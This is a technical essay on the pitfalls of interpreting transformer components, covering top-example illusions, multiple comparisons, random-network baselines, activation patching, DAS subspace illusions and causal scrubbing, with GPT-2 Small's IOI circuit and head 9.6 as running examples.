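| Sentences shown | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

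The most worrying result is that the top sentences for random directions formed patterns as often as those for real neurons. A random direction mixes all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions, and there is no reason to think that BERT uses it for anything in particular. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore not evidence that a direction is a meaningful unit of the model.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion largely to the arrangement of the vectors. BERT puts similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. The four collections also occupy regions different enough that a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its vector. A direction can therefore seem to represent a different topic in each collection without representing any of them, just as the northernmost towns are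 Arctic ports in Norway and Alpine villages in Italy.

Some patterns held up across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into fifths by a neuron's value and checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. Depending on the collection, 23–30% of the neuron–token pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of the pairs showed one in all four collections. That is still far more than would do so by chance in all four, so BERT does have directions with a consistent meaning, but fewer than one in ten of the trends in a single collection appeared in all of them.

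IOI prompts come from 15 templates and are much narrower than any of these collections, so labels based on them, including those for head 9.6, call for caution. Using more varied text helps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next token, and takes its examples from the Pile, a large mixture of datasets. Each neuron's top examples came from at least two parts of the mixture. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest values only in one kind of text. In a mixture, the kind of text with the highest values can also fill the whole list of top examples. Separate lists for each kind of text would show any disagreement between them.

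### Strong examples are unusual examples

A neuron's top-ten list contains only about one in 16,000 of the 164,246 sentences in the Quora collection, so there is little reason to expect those ten to be typical. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was on the lists of 56 neurons. A label based on such a list may describe an odd sentence more than the neuron. Odd sentences don't fully explain the illusion, however, because it persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most distant 10%.

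A label can also fit the strong examples and fail on the weak ones. Kissane and colleagues examined a feature in a small two-layer model that seemed to predict "board" after any token that "board" had followed earlier in the text. They wrote a program to detect this situation and compared its output with the feature's activity. The label was nearly always right when the feature was strongly active, but there were some false positives at low activity. They also searched a million tokens for cases where the program detected the situation but the feature was inactive. They found 68, and judged after reading them that "board" would have been a poor prediction there anyway. The label survived this fairly demanding check, but an ordinary inspection would have shown only the top examples.

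Weak activity matters because it is usually so common. Suppose a direction has a value of 10 on ten examples and a value of 1 on 5,000 others. The weak examples account for 98% of its total activity, but a top-ten list contains none of them. Sampling examples from the whole range of values, as Kissane and colleagues did in their displays, reduces this problem. The problem is also less serious for S7 of head 9.6, because its reported averages cover all the entities and actions in the prompts.

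### Choosing the label after seeing the data

Someone who reads ten examples before thinking of a label can choose from thousands of labels and will naturally pick one that fits, so the fit no longer tests the label. In the table of annotations, both annotators saw a pattern in 14% of the sets of random sentences, and exactly one did in another 38%. On average, a single annotator therefore found a pattern in about a third of these random sets. Individuals also varied a lot. One reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

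Even a much lower error rate can produce many false matches across a whole model. If a particular description, such as "high for names, low for verbs", fits a direction by accident 1% of the time, it would falsely match about 1,000 of every 100,000 directions.

- Among 37,000 directions, about 370 will fit the story by accident.
- Among the 64 QK directions of one head, the chance that at least one fits is 47%, if the accidents are independent.
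- If a researcher would have accepted any of 20 such stories, about 18% of all directions will fit at least one of them, or some 6,700.

Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. A common correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false label in the whole model below 5%, the chance of an accidental fit would have to be no more than about one in 740,000 for each label. Few labels assigned by eye come with any estimate of that chance. The 1% here is only an illustration, but researchers can measure the real rate by applying the same labelling procedure to random directions.

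It is usually easier to choose the label first and then test it on new examples. If accidental matches are independent, only about four of the 370 false labels will fit a second time. But they may not be independent. For instance, a direction that responds to nouns will look like an entity detector on any number of new IOI prompts. The new examples therefore have to differ from the old ones in whatever ways might explain the pattern.

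A label for a component should also be tested on enough examples. If the label fails on a fraction f of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n random cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 10% and n = 30, this is about 4%, so thirty examples without a failure are just enough to make a 10% failure rate implausible at the usual 95% level. With a 5% failure rate, thirty examples would still show no failures about one time in five. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 examples without a failure. These figures assume that the examples are a random sample of the text the claim is about, which hand-picked prompts are not. Resampling methods such as the bootstrap can help answer the separate question of how much an estimate varies with the choice of prompts.

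### Patterns in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time did not correct for the number of places tested in the brain, so it identified some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that research on neural networks has the same problem and worse ones.

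Their demonstration uses a BERT network with random weights, which has had no training and so cannot have learned anything about language. They ran 300 IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each review. Several of the main axes of variation in the averaged activations correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A simple classifier that used the activations also predicted sentiment better than guessing.

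Chance could account for some of the correlations, since a researcher who tests 100 axes at the 5% level expects five false positives. The classifier probably succeeds because random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so a text that contains "awful" still gives different activations from one that contains "wonderful". The classifier can use that difference even though the network does nothing with it. Finding information about sentiment in a component therefore doesn't show that the component computes sentiment.

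Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did a larger comparison using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the normal models and on versions with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and used each description to judge whether the feature was active on highlighted tokens. A good score means the description predicts the feature's activity.

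In many settings, the scores were about as good for the random networks as for the trained ones. The scores were closest in the larger models, while in the smallest ones the random networks scored noticeably lower. Another control replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. The scores then fell to about chance, so the descriptions depend on some regularity in the input.

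The features themselves were different. In the random networks, most features responded to one token or a few, in early and late layers alike. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. Heap and colleagues found that a good average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found something real in a trained model. They don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing real there. The same caution applies to inspection by eye, because a feature that responds only to "the" is very easy to label, and an untrained network can have one.

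### Testing against a randomised network

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record how well the result fits, for example the accuracy of a classifier.
2. Randomise the network's weights, repeat the whole analysis and record the fit again. Do this B times.
3. Count the randomised networks that fit at least as well as the trained one, add 1, and divide by B + 1. The result is the p-value, and a small value means that random networks rarely do as well.

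The test was applied to classifiers trained on BERT's activations, with 20 randomised networks for comparison. For sentiment, the classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for the randomised networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers passed the test.

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and if even one random network matches the trained one, the p-value rises above 0.05. The test was therefore quite likely to miss real differences. The sentiment classifiers did outperform the random networks by a growing margin in later layers, so it would be wrong to conclude that BERT learns nothing about sentiment. More randomised networks would give a clearer answer but require more computing.

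The test could also be used on S7. A researcher would randomise GPT-2 Small many times, decompose head 9.6 in each version and record how well its best direction separates names from verbs. It has to be the best direction because somebody picked S7 from 64 candidates, and comparing it with an arbitrary direction from each random network would make it look more exceptional than it is. Keeping the trained input vectors and randomising only the later weights gives a stricter comparison, because those vectors may already contain much of the difference between names and verbs.

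Méloux and colleagues call the elimination of such false findings "a very low bar". Comparison with a random network is a weak test, since hardly anyone believes that GPT-2 Small computes at random. If S7 passed, the result would show that training had produced a direction that separates the two groups of words unusually well. It would not show whether the direction distinguishes entities from actions or nouns from verbs, because we would expect S7 to pass in either case. It also would not show that the model uses the direction. To support a claim about a component's role, a test has to compare that role with others the component might plausibly have.

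### Inspection as a source of hypotheses

Looking at examples is still useful, because every quantitative test needs a hypothesis and examples are often the quickest way to get one. Current tools such as HeadVis, by Luger and colleagues, are built for this purpose. HeadVis plots all the heads of a model by measures such as how strongly each one attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. Heads at the extremes of such a measure are often worth a closer look.

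Two results from Kissane and colleagues show how well inspection by eye can work when tests follow. GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5, which both attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. While looking at the heads' features, Kissane and colleagues noticed that the examples for head 5.1 tended to contain repeated sequences of two or more tokens. They then generated random text with repeated sequences of different lengths. Head 5.1's average attention to the expected token rose from below 0.3 when one token was repeated to above 0.7 for longer repeats, while head 5.5's was already about 0.7 with one. They also took ordinary text with longer repeats and changed a token so that only one still matched. Head 5.1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's still averaged 0.43.

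The other result filled a gap in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had found that the induction heads pass on some information about the position of the repeated name, but could not say what it was. Three features in layer 5 suggested that it was whether the name had first appeared before or after the word "and". Kissane and colleagues tested this by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. When they changed the names, the text before them and the distance between the two mentions, but kept the name on the same side of "and", the model retained 93% of the logit difference, measured against setting those outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained 43%. The second change should have done little harm if the model had simply been tracking which name came first.

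## Causal tests of one component or direction

Kissane and colleagues tested their idea about "and" by changing activations inside the model and measuring how its answer changed. The same kind of experiment can test a single head or singular direction. Even a correctly run experiment can seem to support a false claim about a component's role, because the result depends on what researchers put in the component's place, what they measure and how the change affects the rest of the model.

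### Measuring an effect

The effect of a component is the output metric with its activation patched, minus the metric on the clean run, in which the model runs normally:

effect = metric(patched run) − metric(clean run)

For IOI, the metric is usually the logit difference. Suppose the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and a researcher replaces the output of head 9.6 with its output on "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". The logits below are invented, but the clean logit difference is close to GPT-2 Small's average.

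| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17.0 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Head 9.6 patched | 16.3 | 13.6 | 2.7 |

The effect is 2.7 − 3.5 = −0.8. The odds in favour of "Mary" over "John" fall from about 33 to 1 to about 15 to 1, so the head was helping the model produce the right name. But "Mary" is still more likely than "John", so an accuracy score would show no effect. The logit difference can also miss effects. If a head raises the logits of both names equally, removing it leaves the difference unchanged.

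*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) uses the same subtraction with probabilities and interprets a negative effect to mean that the component is necessary. That interpretation is too strong for the example above, where the head contributes to an answer that the model can reach without it.

Activation patching has other names, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

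### Damaging a clean run and repairing a corrupted one

A researcher can test whether a component is necessary by damaging it in a clean run and checking whether the answer gets worse. To test whether it is sufficient, the researcher starts from a corrupted run, in which an altered prompt leads to a different answer, and restores only that component's clean activation. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes the sufficiency test, in which a rise in the logit difference indicates success.

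The two tests can disagree about the same component. Imagine two heads that both carry the information needed for an answer:

| How the model uses the heads | Damage one in a clean run | Repair one in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Little or no effect | The answer recovers |
| Both heads are needed | The answer fails | Little or no effect |

A researcher who runs only one of these tests will miss one of the two arrangements. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains patching to non-experts, gives the example of inserting an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves towards "Paris", the activation was sufficient in that context. If it doesn't, *PatchLens* concludes that the relevant information was elsewhere. However, the information might have been in the patched activation but had no effect without a second component.

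A successful repair doesn't show that the component computed the answer itself, because its clean output may depend on earlier components. The clean output of head 9.6, for example, already reflects the effect of the S-inhibition heads, which steered the head towards "Mary". Restoring that output shows that it carries the right name, but doesn't show which component determined the name.

### What to put in a component's place

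*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, groups the various kinds of ablation under activation patching. The choice of replacement can change the measured effect of the same head. Suppose head 9.6 did nothing except add 1 to the logit of the name it copies:

| Replacement for the head's output | Added to "Mary" | Added to "John" | Effect on logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
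| None (clean run) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Average over prompts with random names | About 0 | About 0 | About −1 |
| Output on a prompt with other names | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Output on a prompt where Mary and John swap roles | 0 | 1 | −2 |

In the last row, the intervention removes support for the right answer and adds support for the wrong one, so its effect is twice as large, although the head's role is the same.

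Zero ablation is the simplest choice. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces its use on attention heads to a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues, who removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most removals made little difference. However, a head may never output zero in normal use. Part of its output is the same on every prompt, and later layers may depend on that constant part. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used averages instead.

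Mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the prompts used for the average, so what it removes depends on those prompts. In every IOI prompt, one name occurs twice. If a head's output encodes this repetition, averaging over IOI prompts preserves that information, and the ablation does not show the head's contribution. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three unrelated names. They also averaged within each template to keep the grammatical role of each position the same.

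Averaging also has a drawback, because a blend of many names may not resemble anything the head ever outputs. Resample ablation avoids this by using the output from another prompt. However, the inserted output carries information from that prompt, as in the last row of the table, so the result depends on which prompt is used. Using many source prompts and reporting the spread of results shows this dependence.

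### The three criteria of the IOI study

Wang and colleagues also used ablation to test their 26 heads together. They ran the circuit C by replacing everything outside it with averages, except for the MLP layers, which they left alone. If F is the average logit difference and M is the full model, their three criteria are:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The circuit should perform about as well as the model.
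- **Completeness:** |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every set K of components in the circuit. The two should also respond alike to damage.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K such that removing v from "C without K" changes F substantially.

The completeness test is meant to detect redundancy. If a model contains two identical circuits and can use either one, the first circuit alone is perfectly faithful. But removing that circuit from both the full model and the proposed explanation leaves a model that still works and an explanation with no components.

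| Criterion | Result for the IOI circuit |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Gap of 0.46, so the circuit reaches 87% of the model's 3.56 |
| Completeness | Small gaps for random sets and whole classes of heads, but up to 3.09 for sets found by a search |
| Minimality | Each component changes the logit difference by at least 1% of 3.56 |

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so the search added components to K one at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The largest gap found, 3.09, is 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit and the model behave quite differently under some kinds of damage. Wang and colleagues could not interpret the sets that produced these gaps.

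Faithfulness was also a poor way to choose between circuits. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. But it was easier to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, because the model performed much better than the circuit when the same heads were removed from both.

Of the criteria, minimality applies most directly to single heads, but it is lenient. The researcher may choose whichever K makes a head look important, and the score is the same whether removing the head helps or hurts. In the reduced model described earlier, removing head 9.6 after the other two name movers changed the logit difference by about 6% of 3.56, well above 1%, even though the circuit did slightly better without the head.

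*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that faithfulness scores are also highly sensitive to small changes in the ablation method. They point out that the ablation partly defines the task. If averages from IOI prompts already indicate that a name is repeated, the circuit does not have to detect the repetition. A score of 87% therefore means little unless the reader knows what replaced the activations outside the circuit.

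Scores can exceed 100%. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses a scale on which 1 means the circuit matches the model, and reports a score of 3.48 for one type of ambiguous sentence in the small model Pythia-70M. The score moved slowly towards 1 as the circuit grew. It was probably so high at first because the smaller circuit left out components that make the answer less likely, as the negative name movers do in IOI.

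### When other heads take over

Backup heads are the best-known reason why ablation can miss a component that the model normally uses. Patching the direct path from each of the three name movers to the logits produced large drops in the logit difference, but removing all three heads barely lowered it. The other heads kept their original outputs during the patching, so they could not compensate. During the ablation, the later heads ran again on the altered residual stream, and some of them, the backup heads, began to copy the name.

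Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout may be the cause, but they did not test this. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which rewards models that can work without them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports that McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in large language models, so it isn't limited to name movers. Researchers call it the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

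Kadem and Zheng point out that when two heads do the same job, removing only one makes that head look unimportant, even though removing both shows that the job matters. Reporting the direct effect, the total effect and the effect after removing likely substitutes would show a component's role much more clearly than any one of these numbers.

Interactions can also mislead when no backup head is involved. Researchers often measure a head's effect in an otherwise intact model and then use it to explain what happens when several heads change. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show why patching one head at a time cannot justify this. Here is a simple version of their argument. Head A feeds head B, and B normally outputs the same number as A, so b = a. Both output 0 on the clean prompt. Consider two possible rules for the logit difference:

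| Intervention | a | b | Rule 1: b | Rule 2: b + a(b − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A, and B follows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch A, but hold B at its clean value | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The rules give the same result whenever a researcher patches only one head, whatever values are used. But under rule 2, moving B from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the logit difference when A is clean and 2 when A has changed. A researcher can therefore distinguish the rules only by controlling both heads.

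Kadu and colleagues tested pairs of S-inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2 Small by measuring the effect of the name mover's output before and after changing the S-inhibition head. In a typical run, the two effects differed by 0.007 logits, or 2.6% of the name mover's usual effect, although the largest difference within a run was typically 17%. The differences were also small on average in a repeat on 24 new prompts.

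This result gives some support for adding up the effects of IOI heads, but that support is limited. The experiment fixed the name mover's output by hand, so it excluded the main effect of S-inhibition heads, which is to change where the name movers attend. It also changed only one head of each kind at a time, whereas the backup behaviour appeared when three name movers were removed together. Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory because their comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive.

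### Patching a direction can switch on an unused pathway

Patching a direction inside a component is riskier than patching the whole component. If v is a direction of length one, the patch changes the activation as follows:

new activation = old activation + (p_source − p_old) · v

Here p_source and p_old are the projections of the two activations onto v, or how far each activation extends along v. The patch copies only the projection from the source prompt and leaves the part of the activation at right angles to v unchanged. The result may be a combination that no real prompt would produce.

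Makelov and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a tiny network. For an input x, its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so it always equals the input. The first unit is disconnected because its weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

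Now patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1:

| Patched direction | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as the patch to the third unit, although neither unit it changes carries the signal in normal use. The first unit differs between the two inputs, so the patch has something to copy. Because v also points along the second unit, the patch moves that unit away from 0 for the first time, which changes the output.

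Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on IOI. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. DAS adjusts a direction until patching it has the desired effect on the output. They ran one search in the layer 8 MLP, which contributes little to the IOI circuit, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed and how often the model switched to the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

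| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: the direction found | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: the whole layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: the direction found | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: the same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: everything at that point | 123.6% | 54.8% |

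At least three quarters of the dimensions in the MLP layer's hidden activations are disconnected from its output, because the layer turns 3,072 numbers into 768. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of its effect, which should not happen if the direction describes what the layer normally does. Patching the whole layer even helped the right answer slightly. The residual stream direction passed both checks. It was also close to the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

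In one control, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers and still found a direction in the layer with an even stronger effect on the answer. A successful patch along an optimised direction is therefore weak evidence that the component uses that direction.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object to the word "illusion" and regard these results as facts about how networks spread information over many units. They argue that nothing prevents real inputs from producing activations along disconnected directions, so a faithful description of a representation will often include a disconnected part.

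They illustrate this with the third unit of the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2). The first vector cannot affect the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching along the second alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction seems to fail the check.

However, this figure depends on the vector's length. The patching formula needs a direction of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the problem worse, but after rescaling, the output is 5 and the third unit passes the check. The direction that mixes the first two units also passes. The network has only one output number, so any direction that affects the output has a connected part along the same line, (0, 2, 1). The example is therefore too simple to show whether the check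 works. The results from GPT-2 Small are stronger evidence because its MLP layer outputs 768 numbers.

Wu and colleagues are more persuasive about the evidence from real models. The MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers. They consider this a failure to find any structure, since they routinely report much higher rates in their own studies, around 85% in one case. They also note that the percentage reduction in logit difference can exaggerate tiny changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the answer stays the same.

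The IOI result differs from that example. For a prompt with a logit difference of 3.5, a reduction of 46.7% lowers the odds from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component in a circuit where several contribute to the task. Experiments by Wu and colleagues give this view some support. When they used DAS on head 9.9 alone to change which name it passed on, no answers switched, and they needed up to 11 heads in that layer to get close to the best result. Counting switched answers would therefore make head 9.9 look irrelevant, although it is a known name mover.

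Makelov and colleagues also found misleading directions in experiments that changed the model's answers about facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Wu and colleagues object that each of these directions came from a single pair of facts, so the search could have found a direction that only produces one answer. This criticism does not apply to the IOI experiment, which tested its direction on new names, objects and templates.

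The disagreement is partly about terminology. Both sides accept that the MLP patch had little effect on the final answer and that the residual stream direction is a good one. For claims about a component's role, Makelov and colleagues are still right that a patch along a direction needs to be compared with a patch of the whole component, and with a patch along the same direction after removing its disconnected part.

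### Swapping gender directions

Ahmad and colleagues did carry out one causal test of singular directions, on the gender pronoun task. They selected OV directions that promote words such as "he" or "she" and whose multipliers differ between masculine and feminine prompts. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a direction's multiplier on the current prompt.
2. Subtract it from the direction's average multiplier on prompts of the opposite gender.
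3. Multiply the result by the direction's singular value and by a strength factor, and use this to scale the vector that the direction writes.
4. Add up these vectors for all the chosen directions, add the total to the final residual stream, and compute new logits.

At strength 1, the change is as large as the normal difference between the two kinds of prompt. The logit difference below is the correct pronoun's logit minus the other pronoun's. The last column gives the share of initially correct pronoun predictions that switched to the other pronoun.

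| Directions swapped | Prompts | Strength | Logit difference before | Logit difference after | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | "he" | 1 | 2.53 | −1.10 | 83.5% |
| All | "he" | 2 | 2.53 | −3.82 | 100% |
| All | "she" | 1 | 2.84 | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| All | "she" | 2 | 2.84 | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| All | "she" | 5 | 2.84 | −9.87 | 100% |
| Masculine only | "he" | 1 | 2.53 | 0.60 | 8.9% |
| Masculine only | "he" | 2 | 2.53 | −0.44 | 43.0% |
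| Feminine only | "she" | 1 | 2.84 | 2.05 | 2.8% |
| Feminine only | "she" | 2 | 2.84 | 0.35 | 12.3% |

At natural strength, the intervention reversed most "he" predictions but hardly any "she" predictions. It flipped predictions "with perfect accuracy", as Ahmad and colleagues write, only when amplified.

Much of this asymmetry seems unrelated to the directions. When all the directions are swapped, raising the strength from 1 to 2 lowers the logit difference by about 2.7 for both kinds of prompt. Extrapolating back to strength 0, where the intervention adds nothing, gives 1.62 for "he" prompts and 3.75 for "she" prompts. These values should match the starting values of 2.53 and 2.84, but both are shifted by 0.91 toward "she". The shift is nearly the same when only the masculine or only the feminine directions are swapped.

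Something other than the swap therefore seems to favour "she" in every altered run. The study may have computed the logits slightly differently with and without the intervention. If we subtract this shift towards "she", the swap at natural strength gives the two pronouns nearly equal logits in both cases, with differences of about −0.2 and 0.1.

On this reading, the natural-strength result still shows that the model's normal variation along these few directions substantially affects which pronoun it predicts. The average "he" and "she" prompts are 5.4 logits apart, and the swap covers about half of that distance.

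The amplified results add little evidence that the model uses these directions to represent gender. The directions already point towards pronoun tokens, and the change goes directly into the final residual stream, after which only a normalisation step and the output matrix remain. Adding enough of a vector that points towards "she" will make the model favour "she" over "he", whether or not the model normally uses that vector. At strength 20, the average logit difference on "he" prompts reached −42, far outside the range in the study's normal runs.

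L11.H7.SV0, which promotes feminine words but barely responds to gender, would make a good matched control. Its multiplier differs by only 0.019 between the two kinds of prompt, and its singular value is 22.07, so a swap at natural strength adds a vector of length 0.019 × 22.07 ≈ 0.4. For L10.H9.SV0, which does respond to gender, the length is 0.925 × 9.15 ≈ 8.5. At strength 20, the swap for L11.H7.SV0 would have a length of 8.4, almost the same as for L10.H9.SV0 at natural strength. Strong enough amplification could therefore make an uninformative direction look like a gender switch.

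Editing the final residual stream also prevents later layers from processing the change. Some of the chosen directions belong to layers 9 and 10, whose output normally passes through one or two more layers. Making the same change at the head's output would show whether those layers strengthen it, cancel it or leave it unchanged.

### A test for S7 of head 9.6

Nobody has published a comparable test of the claim that S7 of head 9.6 separates entities from actions. It would not be hard to run, since a researcher can subtract the S7 term from the head's attention score and let the rest of the model run as usual:

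new score = [xᵢMxⱼ − σ₇(xᵢ·u₇)(v₇·xⱼ)] / 8

Replacing the S7 term with its average over the tokens in the prompt (mean ablation) has the same effect here as deleting it (zero ablation), because adding the same number to all the scores leaves the attention weights unchanged.

The averages that Ahmad and colleagues report allow a prediction. Suppose that they describe the last token's scores, and that this token gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.60, "John" 0.10, the verbs 0.10 and the remaining tokens 0.20. S7 adds 3.52 to the names and −4.44 to the verbs before the division by 8. If it adds nothing to the other tokens, deleting it should have this result:

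| Tokens | Weight with S7 | Weight without S7 |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| "John" | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Verbs | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Others | 0.20 | 0.24 |

S7 gives the two names nearly equal scores, so attention to both should fall by the same proportion. This shrinks the gap between their attention weights from 0.50 to 0.39. If the head copies each name in proportion to its weight, the head's direct contribution to the logit difference should therefore fall by about 22%.

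The shift in attention alone would be weak evidence for S7's label, since it follows from the formula and the scores that the study has already reported. A more demanding test would also delete each of the head's other 63 directions, one at a time, and rank all 64 by how much attention moves from names to verbs. If deleting any one of a dozen others moves attention just as strongly, the test gives no reason to apply the label to S7 in particular.

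The researcher should also subtract terms built from random directions within the space the head reads. These terms need to vary across the tokens as much as the S7 term does. Giving them the same singular value would not be enough, because a random direction may hardly overlap with the activations, so removing it would do almost nothing.

The researcher should measure the head's direct contribution to the logit difference with all other heads held at their clean outputs, and then its total effect with later heads free to respond. A small total effect could mean that the backup name movers compensated.

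| Result of deleting S7 | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Attention moves from names to verbs, the head's direct contribution falls, and few controls do as much | S7 helps the head to copy names on this task |
| Attention moves, but the head's direct contribution stays the same | S7 separates the two groups, but the task does not depend on it |
| Attention moves mainly from "Mary" to "John" | S7 helps to choose between the names, and the label misses this |
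| Random directions have similar effects | Any disturbance of this size would do the same |

None of these results would show whether S7 responds to entities or to nouns in general. The researcher would still need to test prompts with nouns that don't name entities, such as "departure", and check how much the effects vary between prompts and whether they also occur in other kinds of text.

Testing all 64 directions and 200 random ones on 1,000 prompts would take 265,000 short runs of a small model, including the clean runs, or twice that to measure both kinds of effect. Ahmad and colleagues did all their experiments on one graphics processor, which could easily handle this.

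## Tests of a whole explanation, and whether more than one can pass

A test of S7 could show that one direction matters for one head. An explanation of a whole behaviour also includes claims about how parts work together. In the IOI circuit, for instance, the S-inhibition heads are supposed to steer the name movers away from the subject, so that the name movers copy the remaining name.

Measuring each part's effect separately does not test an explanation of how the parts work together. Suppose that ablating either head A or head B lowers the logit difference by 1. A may affect the output only through B, or the two heads may contribute separately, so that their effects add up. Ablating both would lower the difference by 1 in the first case and by 2 in the second. Even that experiment wouldn't show what information A passes to B.

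### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in December 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test a whole explanation at once. If the explanation is right, many activations inside the model should be interchangeable, so the method swaps all of these and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

1. Draw the model as a graph, in which nodes are calculations and arrows show which results each calculation uses.
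2. Draw the explanation as a simpler graph, and match each of its nodes to a node of the model.
3. Pick a random reference input. Working backwards from the output, replace each activation that the explanation includes with one from a random input on which the matching node of the explanation has the same value.
4. Replace the activations that the explanation leaves out with their values on any random input.
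5. Repeat this for many reference inputs and average the results.

In an example based on Redwood Research's own, a model receives three numbers. According to the explanation, node A checks whether the first number is above 3, node B checks the second, and node D checks whether A or B is true. Node C and the third number are irrelevant. If the reference input is (5, 2, 7), the swaps could be:

| Node | Value that has to stay the same | Input chosen |
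|---|---|---|
| D | True, as on (5, 2, 7) | (1, 9, 4) |
| A | False, as on (1, 9, 4) | (2, 8, 0) |
| B | True, as on (1, 9, 4) | (0, 6, 5) |
| C | None | (7, 1, 3) |

The model now computes D from the activations from three unrelated inputs. If the explanation is correct, D should still represent "true" and the model should perform as well as before.

Redwood Research scores the result with the loss L, a measure of prediction error:

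performance recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

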